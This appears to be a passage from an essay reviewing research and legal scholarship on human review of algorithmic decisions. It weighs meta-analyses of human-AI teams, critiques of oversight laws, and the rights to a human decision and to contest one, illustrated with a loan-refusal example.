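Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that experiments with different scoring can be compared. The second result contradicts an assumption behind most arguments for human review, that a person and a system together will do better than either would alone.

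The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments with the same design shows both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
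| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The switching rates from the 2025 experiment on explanations show how the losses can arise. Suppose an officer disagrees with a system 100 times and the system is right in 80 of them. If the officer switches to the system's answer in half of those 80 cases and in a third of the other 20, the officer is right about 53 times. Following the system every time would have made the officer right 80 times. If the system were right in only 50 of the disagreements, the same switching rates would make the officer right about 58 times, compared with 50 for either the officer or the system alone.

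The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI did worse when people had to choose between fixed options, as a loan officer does, than when they were creating something, such as a text or an image.

Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). That shortfall is larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference doesn't show that the problem has grown. The shortfall figure also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

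In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, which the earlier analysis hadn't found. Both results are correlations, but the one about dividing the work fits the loan case rather well, since an officer can check whether the payment arrived, which the scoring system can't do.

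More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis gave a person the AI's output and let them make the final decision, as in version B. The findings are much less informative about review on request, where the applicant sends a document that neither the system nor the officer has seen.

### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Green examined 41 laws, policies and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most evidence contradicts their central assumption, that people can reliably catch a system's mistakes. He argues that requiring people to do this makes flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and gives managers someone to blame when the systems fail.

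Green's main example of false comfort is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court worried that COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, might be inaccurate and biased, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the judge's discretion has to be a real safeguard.

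On blame, he cites a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition hadn't failed, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. The detective could have done better but hadn't made the decision to buy the system.

Before agencies use a system, Green wants them to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval. If a decision follows fixed rules, a trustworthy system could handle most of it. If it needs a lot of discretion, people should decide, and they should use a system only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

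A lender could run such a test on past applications with planted errors, and it would cost much less than a year of useless reviews. The proposal for public approval is harder to apply to a private company. Green's reading of the evidence also seems a little too bleak, since staff at the Allegheny child-welfare hotline caught many wrong scores. He mentions that result, but sets it against others where errors misled experts.

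The EDPS agrees with much of the diagnosis. It says organisations shouldn't use human oversight to justify a defective system or make the operator a scapegoat. But it still supports oversight as one safeguard among several. It recommends designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes fail, with outside audits, rotating staff and published test results.

### A human decision or a better machine?

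In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) finds no general justification for such a right. For tasks that either a person or a machine can do, he thinks the machine will often make fewer mistakes. He also doubts that dignity justifies the right, since a welfare claimant may feel more humiliated by an official who sizes them up in two minutes than by a computer, and the official may simply dislike them.

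Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system shouldn't rely on flawed training data and should perform as well as is normal in its field. He accepts that machines aren't suited to decisions with a moral element or with too little data to learn from.

Huq argues against individual appeals in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. People with money and education are more likely to appeal, whether or not the machine was wrong about them. If wealthy families challenge correct grades and a sympathetic reviewer raises them, the appeals add errors and widen the gap between rich and poor. Huq prefers compulsory audits, which cover everyone's results.

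One of Huq's own examples partly undermines this. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those labels were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% were false. If the cases were comparable, human involvement prevented almost half of the false accusations that claimants would have faced from the system alone. Huq rightly says that 44% is not much better than flipping a coin, and a working system would have prevented more false accusations.

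An audit also does little for an individual. Even if it found that the lender's scores were accurate for 95% of applicants, our applicant's record would still show a missed payment that never happened. Huq discusses the value of hearing from the person affected, but his argument about accuracy deliberately leaves out new evidence, which is the strongest practical reason for a review.

### The right to contest

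In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems. They base this right on due process, the principle that people should get notice of a serious decision and a fair chance to respond to it. On this view, a hearing has value beyond correcting errors because it treats the person as entitled to respond.

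This explains why a fair process might matter even to an applicant who loses. But a hearing hardly respects the applicant if the reviewer can't or won't change the decision, so the dignity argument depends on the review being real. Solove and Matsumi (2024) face a similar difficulty, because they argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle, but accept that humans often review algorithmic output badly.

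Kaminski and Urban also ask how precise the right should be. Legislators can write exact rules or broad standards, and can guarantee only a procedure or also say when the person should win. For example, a broad procedural standard might require a lender to give the applicant "a fair reconsideration". A more exact rule could require the lender to withdraw any refusal based on an entry that the applicant disproves within 30 days. The GDPR's right to contest is closer to the broad standard, which is partly why it is so unclear whether a reviewer has to decide afresh.

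The exact rule would help our applicant more and be easier to enforce. But it would not help the diver, whose record is accurate and who needs a reviewer with some freedom.

Individual challenges can also improve the system for others. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that contesting one decision can uncover a wider error and save money in the long run. Most people never challenge a decision, so this answers part of Huq's objection about who appeals only if the organisation also corrects the same mistake for people who didn't appeal.

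### Do people find human review fairer?

Green cites studies from 2018 which found that people see algorithms' decisions as less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. In one study, some participants thought it was unfair for a system to make an important decision from past data at all.

These studies compare human decisions with automated ones, so they don't show whether people think an automated refusal is fairer once someone has reviewed it, or whether they would still think so after learning that the review took 20 seconds. Attitudes probably also depend on the subject, as they did in the British citizens' juries.

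Preferring human judgement can lead to worse decisions. According to Huq, the city of Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective system for finding dangerous water pipes in 2018 because residents objected, and returned to human judgement, which found far fewer. He suspects that the next generation may find machine decisions quite ordinary. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise predicts that people may in time call for decisions by AI.

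One reason to offer review is that people who feel they had a hearing may accept a refusal more easily. But perceived fairness is a poor measure of whether the review works, because a polite letter about a careful human assessment could make applicants feel better about a decision that nobody checked.

### What review costs

Reviewers cost money and delay decisions, and they can add bias of their own, as Kentucky's judges seem to have done in bail cases. Green also cites experiments in which seeing a risk score led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, so the score can bias even a reviewer who disagrees with it.

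Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people a month, 60 of them because of false entries, and has 100 hours a month for review. An officer could spend six minutes on each refusal, which is long enough to read a short file. But most of the false entries will look genuine, because the applicants have the documents that disprove them.

Alternatively, the lender could spend an hour on each of the 40 applicants who ask for a review and send evidence. It could use the other 60 hours to check 60 randomly chosen refusals from the rest with the companies that reported the data. If about 6% of those refusals also rest on false entries, the random check should find three or four of them, and each could lead the lender to other false entries from the same source.

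The second plan looks like better value, but it depends on lenders telling people in refusal letters what counted against them. Most refusals would also involve no human, so an EU lender would first need to qualify for one of the GDPR's exceptions.
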